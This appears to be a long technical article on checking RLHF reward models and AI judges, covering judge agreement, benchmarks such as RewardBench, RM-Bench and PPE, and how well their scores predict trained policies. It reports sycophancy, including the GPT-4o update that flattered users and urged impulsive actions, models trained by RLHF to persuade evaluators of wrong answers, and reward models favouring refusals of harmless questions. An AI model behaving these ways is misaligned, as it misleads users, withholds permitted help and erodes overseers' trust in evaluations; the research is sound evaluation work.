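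Two further comparisons that Lee and colleagues ran on summaries show how poorly a judge's agreement with people, on its own, predicts the size of the effect on the trained policy. Changing the judge's prompt raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and people preferred the policy trained on the better labels 59% of the time. When a much smaller judge that agreed with people only 62.7% of the time replaced the original, the policy still beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons, against 71% with the large judge, a difference that was not statistically significant. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those two win rates imply that the better policy would win about 54% of direct comparisons, so the 15-point difference in agreement appeared to have a smaller effect than the 2-point one.

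Chance may explain part of this, since each comparison involved only two policies. The form of the labels may explain more, because the reward model learned from the probabilities the judges gave each response, such as 60% for A and 40% for B. The agreement rate counts a wrong label at 51% the same as one at 99%, but the first does far less harm in training. Many of the small judge's wrong labels may have been close to 50%.

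The training method also mattered. When Lee and colleagues used the small judge's scores directly as rewards, instead of training a reward model on its labels, the policy beat the starting model 74% of the time, up from 68%. People also preferred it to the policy trained with the reward model in 60% of direct comparisons. The researchers suggest that using the scores directly avoided the errors a reward model makes in copying the judge, and worked better as the policy's responses changed. Checking the judge's labels alone could not have predicted this improvement.

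Correcting a small part of an AI judge's labels can also have a large effect. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on AI labels, used it to choose 6% to 7% of the pairs for people to label, and then had the improved reward model relabel the whole dataset. Training with DPO on these labels produced a policy with a higher win rate than training on human labels alone. Having people label the same number of randomly chosen pairs worked less well. The choice of pairs probably contributed to the difference, but the relabelling might have too, since the random baseline didn't include it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses, so the results may not hold for human judges.

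### Learning to flatter

Favouring flattery is the best-documented systematic error in human feedback. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined about 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and found that whether a response matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which response the raters preferred.

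"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" compares responses to 266 common misconceptions, some endorsing the false belief and others correcting it. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a well-written flattering response to a plain correction 95% of the time. It preferred flattery less often when the correction also explained the mistake, but still did so almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions. People usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. Selecting responses that such reward models scored highly, or training a model to produce them, sometimes made the responses less truthful.

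Comparing the labels with experts' labels would catch some of these errors, because experts recognise more of the false beliefs. But experts may also like being agreed with on matters outside their field.

OpenAI met this problem in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It rolled out an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate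 the effect of the ratings, but it acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

| Check before release | What OpenAI reported |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good, including most tests of behaviour |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy as the problem |
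| Evaluation of sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial tested the finished model, but a developer can check the feedback source earlier by asking experts to judge a sample of conversations that users have already rated. It can then compare the experts' verdicts with the users' ratings, separately for responses that agreed with the user and responses that did not. OpenAI doesn't describe such a comparison in its account.

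The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, proposed, among other remedies, letting more users test models before release. On its own, this would collect more of the kind of feedback that had already been favourable. In its fuller account, the company added sycophancy evaluations to the release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when user trials look good.

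### When human approval is both the reward and the test

Casper and colleagues explain that such failures are easy to miss because developers usually can't compare a reward model with the true quality they care about. Instead, they train a policy with it and ask people to evaluate the policy's responses. Both the labels and the evaluation depend on human approval. If a response wins approval without being good, the reward model learns to reward it, the policy learns to produce it, and the evaluators approve of it again.

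Suppose a model answers half of its questions correctly, and evaluators approve of all the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is 70%. If training only makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that evaluators approve of 60% of them, the approval rate rises to 80%. The developer sees a 10-point improvement, although the model is no more accurate.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed labelling errors carrying over into trained models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used a standard RLHF process to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct. The researchers could check the outputs independently, so they could tell when the evaluators were wrong. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the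 tasks, even though the researchers hadn't asked them to deceive anyone. The share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs.

The evaluators' accuracy therefore fell because the policy had changed, even though the type of evaluator and the instructions were the same. A known-answer score from before training would have overstated how reliably they could judge the trained model. To detect this, a developer can give the same raters outputs from before and after training, using tasks whose answers are known but hidden from the raters, and compare the share of wrong outputs they accept. If that share rises, some of the apparent improvement comes from persuasion. An AI judge that learned from human preferences may accept the same convincing mistakes as the raters.

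## Scoring a reward model on a benchmark

A reward model needs its own check because it can reproduce its training labels poorly or fail on prompts unlike those it was trained on. Developers usually run it on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with responses of known quality, and count how often it gives the best response the highest score. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes to run on a typical reward model with eight billion parameters.

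### Two responses or four

One item in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is about Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box is both alive and dead until someone looks. The chosen response correctly describes it as an illustration of quantum superposition. The rejected response is the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition". The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B gave the correct version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. This counts as a full success, because accuracy depends only on which score is higher. When the wrong version included an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, it scored 4.66, so the model failed that comparison.

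An item in RewardBench 2 has four responses. One prompt gives a triangle's angles as 27°, 73° and 80° and asks what kind of triangle it is. The correct response says it is acute and scalene, and the three wrong ones say it is obtuse. Suppose a reward model scores the correct response 2.1 and the others 2.3, 1.4 and 0.8. The correct response scores higher than two of the three wrong ones, but the reward model gets no credit because it scored a wrong response highest.

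A reward model that scored at random would put the correct response first 50% of the time with two responses and 25% of the time with four. The 25% is higher than the 12.5% that three independent comparisons would give, because all three comparisons use the same score for the correct response. If that score is high by luck, it can win all three.

The lower chance level leaves more room between guessing and the best models, but it also makes scores from the two formats hard to compare. If the scores of right and wrong responses follow bell curves of equal width, a reward model that scores the right response higher in 80% of pairs would pick the right response out of four about 61% of the time, and one that does so in 95% of pairs would pick it about 88% of the time. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, and some of that drop comes from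 the format alone.

### RewardBench and the problem of style

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out parts of existing preference datasets. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) reports that disagreement between raters limited accuracy on those sets to between 60% and 70%. The paper's benchmark, RewardBench, has 2,985 prompts with two responses each. Lambert and colleagues tried to choose pairs in which one response is verifiably better, for example because the other contains a bug or a false statement.

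The prompts fall into four sections. Chat has 358 pairs from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, two tests of chat models. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, including some in which the rejected response looks polished but answers a slightly different question. Safety has 740, which cover dangerous requests and harmless ones that contain alarming words. Reasoning has 1,431, which compare correct code with buggy code and human-written maths solutions with faulty machine-written ones.

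The overall score is an average of these sections and a fifth one, made up of older preference test sets, that counts half as much. The leading model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, therefore scored

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

Many of the easier chat pairs compare responses from a strong model and a much weaker one, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Alpaca 7B. A reward model can get these right by recognising the stronger model's style, regardless of whether the response is true. The maths pairs may give a similar clue, because a person wrote one solution and a model wrote the other. The reward model FsfairX scored 99.4 on Chat but only 65.1 on Chat Hard.

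RM-Bench removes much of this clue because GPT-4o wrote both responses in most items, although an uncensored model wrote the harmful ones. The prompts come from existing tests of chat, code, maths and safety. For chat, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into good answers, and human annotators checked the results. For code and maths, they sampled several answers to each prompt and used unit tests or reference solutions to pick a correct one and an incorrect one.

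They then prepared each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Comparing every version of the chosen response with every version of the rejected one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| Comparisons | Which response has the richer style | Score of a judge that looks only at style |
|---|---|---|
| Three "easy" | The chosen one | 100% |
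| Three "normal" | Neither | 50% |
| Three "hard" | The rejected one | 0% |

A judge that looked only at style would average 50%, the same as one that guessed, but their three separate scores would differ. In 2024, leading reward models averaged 46.6% on the hard comparisons, which is below chance. Overall accuracy has since risen from 70.1% for a leading model in the original paper to 82.6% for a newer one, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026).

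### Votes and checkable answers

Planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own, so Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) from unaltered model responses. One part consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, where users compare responses from two anonymous models. A reward model's accuracy is how often it prefers the response the user voted for, excluding ties.

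Since people disagree about many of these pairs, no reward model could match every vote. Frick and colleagues therefore also use the reward model's choices to rank the 20 chat models in the data and compare that ranking with the one based on the votes. Random disagreement about single pairs largely averages out in a ranking, but a preference that most voters share, such as for long answers, does not.

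The other part has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of general knowledge, science, maths, programming and instruction following. For each prompt, one of four language models wrote 32 responses, and the original test's checker marked each as right or wrong. The team mostly left out prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right.

With 32 responses, a developer can see how the accuracy of best-of-N sampling changes as the pool grows. Suppose a reward model's top choice is correct 40% of the time with one response, 55% with eight and 48% with 32. The benchmark records both the peak of 55% and the final 48%. The drop suggests that the larger pool contains more wrong responses that the reward model overrates. Many reward models showed such a drop on the programming test.

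PPE also includes a simpler test that pairs one right response with one wrong one. The best reward model in the paper, Athene-RM-70B, averaged 69% on these pairs but only 59% on the science questions. A baseline that always picked the longer response scored 31% on programming, so the longer program was usually the wrong one. Two actual reward models also scored below 50% on programming.

RMB, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2024, covers a wider range of everyday requests. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) gives its size as 25,845 test instances across 49 applications. RMB includes best-of-N items as well as pairs, and its prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An AI judge decides which response is better, so a high score shows only agreement with that judge.

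### The six domains of RewardBench 2

About 70% of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users. The table shows how the researchers determined the right answer in each domain. It also gives the scores of the top reward model in their paper, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and of Gemini 2.5 Pro used as an AI judge.

| Domain | Prompts | How the team settled the right answer | Skywork | Gemini |
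|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two AI judges had to agree | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program checked the constraint | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Majority vote among model answers, then a manual check | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Written rubrics applied by GPT-4o, then a manual check | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | The rejected responses answer an altered prompt | 98.4 | 80.5 |
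| Ties | 102 | Manual checks of questions with several right answers | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Overall | 1,865 | Unweighted average of the six domains | 84.1 | 79.5 |

The score of 84.1 comes from the 2025 paper, and newer models may have scored higher since, so a developer should check the live leaderboard before choosing one.

Precise instruction following is the weakest domain for nearly every leading model. Each prompt includes a constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u", that one of four responses meets and the other three break. The same language model wrote all four responses to keep their general quality similar. Skywork scored 66.3 and Gemini 61.9, while most of the other leading models scored between 35 and 55. Guessing would give 25. With only 160 prompts, Skywork's score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so its lead over Gemini could be luck.

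Equal weighting gives these 160 prompts as much influence on the overall score as the 495 in Focus. If each prompt counted equally instead, Skywork's overall score would be about 89.

The answer key is also less certain in some domains than in others. For Factuality, the researchers discarded about 30% of items because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed about them, which probably removed some of the hardest ones. They also found that reward models spotted errors inserted on instruction more easily than errors that arose naturally, and the final set includes both.

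**Scoring ties.** Ordinary accuracy doesn't work for a request such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. The Ties score combines two tests: whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between the right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

Suppose a reward model scores three right answers, red, green and blue, at 3.0, 2.6 and 2.5, and a wrong answer, brown, at 1.9. The lowest right answer is 0.6 above brown, and the right answers differ by at most 0.5, so the model passes both tests. If red scored 4.0 instead, the right answers would differ by up to 1.5 and the model would fail the second test. A policy trained on those scores would gain more by switching from blue to red than from brown to blue, and might learn to answer "red" every time.

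An AI judge doesn't naturally produce a score with decimals, so the researchers tried two ways of testing one. In the first, the judge picks the best of the four responses. In the second, it rates each response from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several responses the same rating, and a judge earns half a point if the correct response ties for first place with one other. The paper reports whichever method worked better for each judge, which slightly favours judges over reward models.

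### Judging an agent's actions

These benchmarks test judgements of written responses, but developers increasingly train agents, which are models that carry out tasks through actions such as clicking, typing and opening pages. AgentRewardBench, published in 2025 by Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, checks AI judges' assessments of recorded web agent runs against experts' reviews. The judge has to read the whole sequence of actions, because an agent can reach a confirmation page even after booking the wrong date.

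The judge also has to decide whether a single run succeeded, rather than which of two is better, so accuracy can be misleading. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30 of 100 runs, and the judge approves 24 of the successes and 14 of the failures. The judge's accuracy is 80%, but 14 of the 38 runs it approved, or 37%, are failures. A developer who trained the agent on the approved runs would also be training it on those failures.

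### What inflates a score

**Reused prompts** are the most common weakness. RewardBench, RM-Bench and the checkable part of PPE all take prompts from public tests that developers also use on finished models. If a developer later evaluates a policy on one of those tests, the shared prompts can make the benchmark seem to predict the policy's performance better than it would on new prompts. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with twenty widely used tests and found no overlap.

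**Leakage** can affect a benchmark just as it affects known-answer questions. Benchmark items, or close copies, can get into a reward model's training data by accident, because preference datasets often combine many public sources. The second version of the Skywork preference dataset, released in 2024, omits pairs from the first version whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Unpublished prompts protect a benchmark only until its release. Frick and colleagues point out that they can collect new votes at any time, which would largely deal with leakage in the part of PPE that uses votes.

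**Tuning to the benchmark** inflates a score even without leakage. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a reward model that are all equally good at precise instruction following, and keeps the one that scores highest on RewardBench 2's 160 prompts for that skill. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the winner would score about 7 points above its true accuracy by chance alone. Choosing training data or settings by their effect on a benchmark also inflates the score.

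Style cues help a reward model score well whenever the chosen responses look different from the rejected ones. The source of the responses can also affect the score. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from the language model they were built on, so if one family of models had written most of the chosen responses in a benchmark, reward models built on that family would have an advantage. RewardBench 2 reduces this risk by using responses from 20 models.

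**Partial reporting** makes published scores hard to compare. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) used 100 items from each of five RewardBench 2 domains to develop its method, tested it on the remaining items in those domains, and left out the sixth domain, Ties. Setting aside the development items is sensible, but the resulting average is not the standard one. Leaving out Ties can also change a ranking. The judge LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B averages higher than Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B across all six domains (80.5 to 78.4), but lower across the five without Ties (78.5 to 79.5).

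Some evidence suggests that developers have tuned reward models to the original RewardBench. When Malik and colleagues compared scores on the two versions, the correlation was weaker for other teams' reward models than for their own, which they had not chosen for high RewardBench scores. They describe the difference as a sign of potential "metric capture", meaning that developers may have improved the score more than the quality it was supposed to measure.

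Part of the difference could have other explanations. Outside models vary more in design and training data. The researchers' own collection also included some deliberately bad models, trained on flipped labels, and models that score very low on both versions raise the correlation. Among 17 of their models, the correlation between the two versions is 0.97. Without the three weakest, it falls to about 0.90, which is still high.

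Four outside reward models have scores in both *RewardBench 2* and *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*:

| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.1 | 95.0 | 71.1 | 72.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 70.0 | 75.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 93.7 | 82.6 | 78.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 93.4 | 81.6 | 75.5 |

Of the four models, the one that scores highest on RewardBench scores lowest on RewardBench 2. Four models are too few to explain this, and their RewardBench scores lie within 1.6 points of each other. When leading models score this close together near the top of the scale, the benchmark no longer helps a developer choose between them. For a new reward model, the original RewardBench is now mainly useful for spotting serious faults.

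### Choosing a benchmark and reading its scores

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recommends matching the benchmark to the kind of reward model and its intended use. For example, a reward model that grades each step of a solution needs a test such as ProcessBench, which requires it to find the first wrong step. For models that grade whole responses or runs, the choice depends on what the developer wants from the policy.

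| Intended use | Scores to look at |
|---|---|
| Picking the best of many maths or programming answers | PPE's curves for 1 to 32 responses; Math in RewardBench 2 |
| Training a chat assistant that people like using | PPE's human votes, with RM-Bench's hard comparisons as a check on style |
| Reducing invented facts | Factuality in RewardBench 2; Chat in RM-Bench |
| Following exact formats | Precise instruction following in RewardBench 2 |
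| Keeping answers varied | Ties in RewardBench 2 |
| Deciding when to refuse | Safety in RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench |
| Selecting successful runs by a web agent | AgentRewardBench |

The developer needs safety scores from both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Each item in RewardBench 2's Safety domain has one response that declines the request, which is the right answer, and three that comply. A reward model that always favoured refusals would therefore score close to 100%, but a policy trained with it might refuse harmless questions. RM-Bench can reveal this bias because it includes 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where refusing is the wrong answer.

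Averages hide such differences. Lambert, who worked on both versions of RewardBench, told VentureBeat in *Your AI models are failing in production* that users should evaluate models on the dimensions that matter most to them instead of relying on a single score. For example, Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same starting model. The one trained on Skywork's preference data averaged 66.7 on RewardBench 2, and the one trained on a dataset called Tulu averaged 63.5. The Skywork version scored much higher on Focus (93.7 to 71.3) but lower on Factuality (62.9 to 74.3). A developer whose main concern is invented facts should prefer the Tulu version, despite its lower average.

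## How well benchmark scores have predicted the trained model

A benchmark score helps a developer choose a reward model only if higher-scoring reward models produce better policies. Researchers test this by using several reward models in the same way on the same starting model, then computing the correlation between the benchmark scores and the results. A correlation of 1 means the results rise with the scores in a straight line, 0 means there is no straight-line trend, and a negative value means higher scores tended to go with worse results. Most of these studies cover only a few reward models.

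### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind to validate PPE. They chose nine general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. They then had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model to pick preference pairs from these responses, and trained a separate copy of Llama on each set of pairs with DPO. Only the choice of reward model differed between the nine runs.

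For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared responses from the nine trained policies and three unaltered Llama models without knowing which model wrote each response. The team converted their 12,190 votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model. The best policy scored 1216, the starting model 1178 and the worst policy 1172, each with a margin of error of about 10 points. The 44-point gap between the best and worst policies means that the best would win about 56% of votes against the worst. Four of the nine policies scored slightly below the model they started from.

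Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted these scores best, with a correlation of about 0.77. The nine reward models' ranking on RewardBench correlated negatively with the scores. PPE also uses the votes to check whether a reward model puts 20 chat models in the right order, but that measure had almost no correlation with the scores. Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy does better because it examines every pair, whereas a ranking of whole models averages out the detail. Among the tests with checkable answers, maths was the most informative.

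The researchers also compared two ways of combining a reward model's scores on different kinds of prompt, such as hard prompts, maths and programming. Giving more weight to the weakest categories predicted the votes better than averaging on nearly every measure, and raised the correlation for accuracy to 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one domain during training, so strength elsewhere doesn't compensate.

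### What nine reward models can show

A correlation from nine cases is imprecise. The usual way to get an interval is to transform the correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.77 and n = 9, z is 1.02 and the standard error is 0.41. The 95% interval for z runs from 0.22 to 1.82, which converts back to correlations from about 0.22 to 0.95. At the lower end, accuracy would explain about 5% of the variation in the votes, and at the upper end about 90%. The interval for 0.80 is 0.29 to 0.96, so the experiment can't establish that the weakest domain predicts better than the average. The same pattern on other measures adds little, because every measure was compared with the same nine outcomes.

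The 0.77 is also the best of 74 correlations. The team compared the outcome with seven measures in each of seven categories of human votes, and with five measures on each of five tests with checkable answers. If all 74 combinations were useless and unrelated to one another, there would be about a 43% chance that at least one reached 0.77. The real chance is lower because the measures overlap heavily, and accuracy is the first measure most people would have tried. Even so, the best of 74 results is likely to shrink if the experiment is repeated.

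Much of the evidence on the checkable tests depends on one reward model, Athene-RM-70B. In the published scores, the correlation between average accuracy on those tests and the Arena score is 0.60 with that model and 0.33 without it. PPE also had an advantage over RewardBench in this comparison, because its votes came from the same platform as the final votes, and 7,000 of the training prompts came from the same pool of conversations as PPE's prompts.

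RewardBench's negative correlation may be partly due to testing only high scorers. A benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones and still be useless for ranking the good ones, because the differences among them are small and partly noise. If the nine had included some poor reward models, RewardBench might well have correlated positively with the votes. But developers also choose among high scorers, and in this experiment the RewardBench ranking would have misled them.

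### Ten reward models and a known standard

Human votes are a noisy measure of quality, so Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a reward model as the standard instead. They trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model in turn stood in for true human preference, and the other nine were treated as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 combinations. They measured a copy's accuracy by how often it preferred the same response as the standard on RewardBench's items.

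They used each reward model for best-of-N sampling and for PPO, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct both times. To measure success, they compared the improvement from using a copy with the improvement from using the standard itself:

share of the possible gain = (score with the copy − starting score) / (score with the standard − starting score)

If the standard scores the starting model at 1.0, a policy trained on the standard at 3.0, and a policy trained on the copy at 2.2, then training on the copy produced 60% of the gain from training on the standard.

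The correlation between accuracy and this kind of success was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy accounted for about 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively. Copies with similar accuracy sometimes led to quite different results. Wen and colleagues attribute the gap between the methods to best-of-N being more stable and staying closer to the starting model. Their PPO runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which left them more exposed to flaws in the reward model than most developers' runs would be.

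The choice of test prompts affected the correlation. For best-of-N, accuracy on maths prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with success on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. PPO did not show this pattern. Accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.15 with success on maths, possibly because training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's behaviour on others. When GPT-4o rewrote some of the test prompts, the correlation for PPO weakened steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew. The correlation for best-of-N was less sensitive to rewording.

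How well a benchmark predicted results also depended on the quality of its test responses. The most predictive pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a very good response with a middling one for PPO. PPO moves the policy further, so more of the reward model's comparisons during training are between good responses, and errors in those comparisons do more damage. A benchmark can't reveal those errors if all its rejected responses are obviously bad.

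Using the policy's own responses as test responses did not reliably help. Compared with RewardBench's original responses, they lowered the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N and raised it from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO.

Using five responses per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. For the same total number of responses, having more per prompt was generally better than having more prompts. When Wen and colleagues instead fixed the number of comparisons that annotators would have to make, extra responses helped best-of-N only up to a point and made no significant difference for PPO.

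All the copies in this study differed from the standard because of random flips, so the experiment provides little evidence about reward models with a strong systematic error, such as favoring flattery. Accuracy might predict the results of training less well for those reward models.

### A strong link for best-of-N and a weak one for PPO

Malik and colleagues also compared the two methods when they validated RewardBench 2. For best-of-N, they generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of maths, programming, reasoning, factual recall and general instruction following. Each of 113 reward models chose one response per prompt, and the team scored the chosen responses. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average scores on the seven tests. Treating the 113 models as independent gives an interval of 0.82 to 0.91 for this correlation, much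 narrower than the one for PPE.

The design favours a high correlation because the reward models varied widely in quality and Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the responses. Stronger models answered so many questions correctly that choosing among their responses made little difference. The benchmark score is therefore likely to matter less for tasks that a developer's policy already does well.

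The team used PPO to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with 17 of its own reward models and averaged each policy's scores on nine tests. The starting model averaged 54.1. The table groups the runs by how well the reward model matched the policy.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Result after PPO | Result with best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine decent ones, matched to the policy | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
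| Three poor ones, matched to the policy | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Three built on another line of models | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

The best-of-N and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

Among the nine decent, matched reward models, benchmark scores spanned almost 19 points, with no visible effect on the results after PPO. The published scores give a correlation of −0.26 for these nine, but their PPO results lie within 1.2 points of each other, so there was almost no variation to predict. For best-of-N, the correlation across the same nine is 0.71, although much of that comes from the lowest-scoring model.

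Across all 17 runs, the correlation for PPO is 0.72, but it falls to 0.21 without one very bad reward model, which Malik and colleagues had trained on flipped labels. As in the comparison between the two versions of RewardBench, a few very bad reward models can raise the overall correlation even when it is weak among the decent ones.

The third row shows the effect of model lineage, the series of models from which a reward model or policy descends. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and the best results with best-of-N, but they improved the Tulu policy by at most about 2 points. One of them was trained with the same data, learning rate and number of passes as two reward models built on Tulu. It scored 69.5 on RewardBench 2, against 60.0 and 58.9 for the other two, but the policy trained with it averaged only 56.4, against 59.5 and 60.3. Llama 3.1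 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 8B SFT both descend from the same Llama base model, so even a difference in later training affected the results.

The other benchmarks the team tried failed in the same way. On the original RewardBench, all five mismatched reward models outscored all nine decent matched ones but led to worse policies. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend taking the data and training method behind a high-scoring reward model and applying them to a model from the policy's own lineage. Using a high-scoring reward model directly is safer for best-of-N sampling than for training the policy.

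Lineage doesn't explain every result. In the PPE experiment, the policy scored 1176 when trained with Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model from its own family, and 1204 when trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward, which came from another family. That experiment used the reward models to label pairs for DPO, which may make a mismatch matter less. It is still unclear why mismatched reward models fail under PPO.

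The reported PPO results also make training look somewhat better than it was, because they come from the best checkpoint in each set of runs. If a policy improved and then collapsed, the table would show only the improvement.

### Style and the reasons behind a verdict

Plain accuracy may predict poorly because a reward model can prefer the right response for the wrong reason, such as its style. Liu and colleagues examined the effect of style when they validated RM-Bench. They used four reward models trained on equal amounts of data from different preference datasets, and the policies that earlier researchers had trained with those models using PPO. They measured a policy's dependence on style by how far its score on a chat test fell after a statistical correction for length and formatting.

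In RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons, the wrong response has the richer style. Reward models that were more accurate on these comparisons led to policies that depended less on style. This is direct evidence that a bias in the reward model carries over into the policy, and that a suitable benchmark can detect that bias before training. The comparison included only four reward models, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

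Liu and colleagues also correlated RM-Bench scores with the policies' results in maths, programming and safety. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with a correlation of 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The p-value is consistent with 12 data points, with four reward models each counted once in each of the three areas. Since these points aren't independent, the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers also used hard comparisons for maths and safety but style-matched comparisons for programming. They argue that code tends to have a uniform style, but choosing the type of comparison by area makes a chance correlation more likely.

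*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies AI judges that explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. In one of its examples, a user says a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly picks a sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but does so because the sympathetic reply has bullet points. Ordinary accuracy counts this as correct, but a policy trained with the judge might learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

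The researchers first compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores differed by less than a percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, once with each judge. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

To find out why, Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark item and checked whether the judge's reasons matched it. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. The gap was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks. They then calculated a stricter score that counts an item only if both the verdict and the reasons are right.

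| Benchmark | Correlation of verdict accuracy with the policy's results | Correlation of the stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 |

The contrast is striking but depends heavily on one judge, RRM-32B. The correlations are consistent with a sample of seven judges, made up of RRM-32B and six others whose results the paper gives in full. Among those six, the correlation with the policy's results is 0.81 for verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 and 0.90 for the stricter score. RRM-32B's unexpected collapse accounts for most of the drop in accuracy's correlation from 0.81 to 0.37. Missing that collapse is still an important failure for a developer, because a check should above all identify the judge that will ruin the policy. But a single case can't show how often accuracy misses a collapse or how reliably the stricter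 score would catch another.

Lai and colleagues trained two of the six other judges to match Gemini's explanations, so the stricter score partly measures how well that training worked. The method may also penalise a judge that reaches the correct verdict for a valid reason other than Gemini's. The researchers acknowledge this but consider it a small problem in practice, because strong models' reasons rarely failed to match Gemini's.

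Training a judge only to get verdicts right can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. A developer who compared the two versions only by accuracy would miss the increase in mismatched reasons.

### The results side by side

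| Study | Reward models | Use | Measure of success | Correlation with benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | Labels for DPO | Blind human votes | 0.77 to 0.80 for PPE's best measures; negative for RewardBench |
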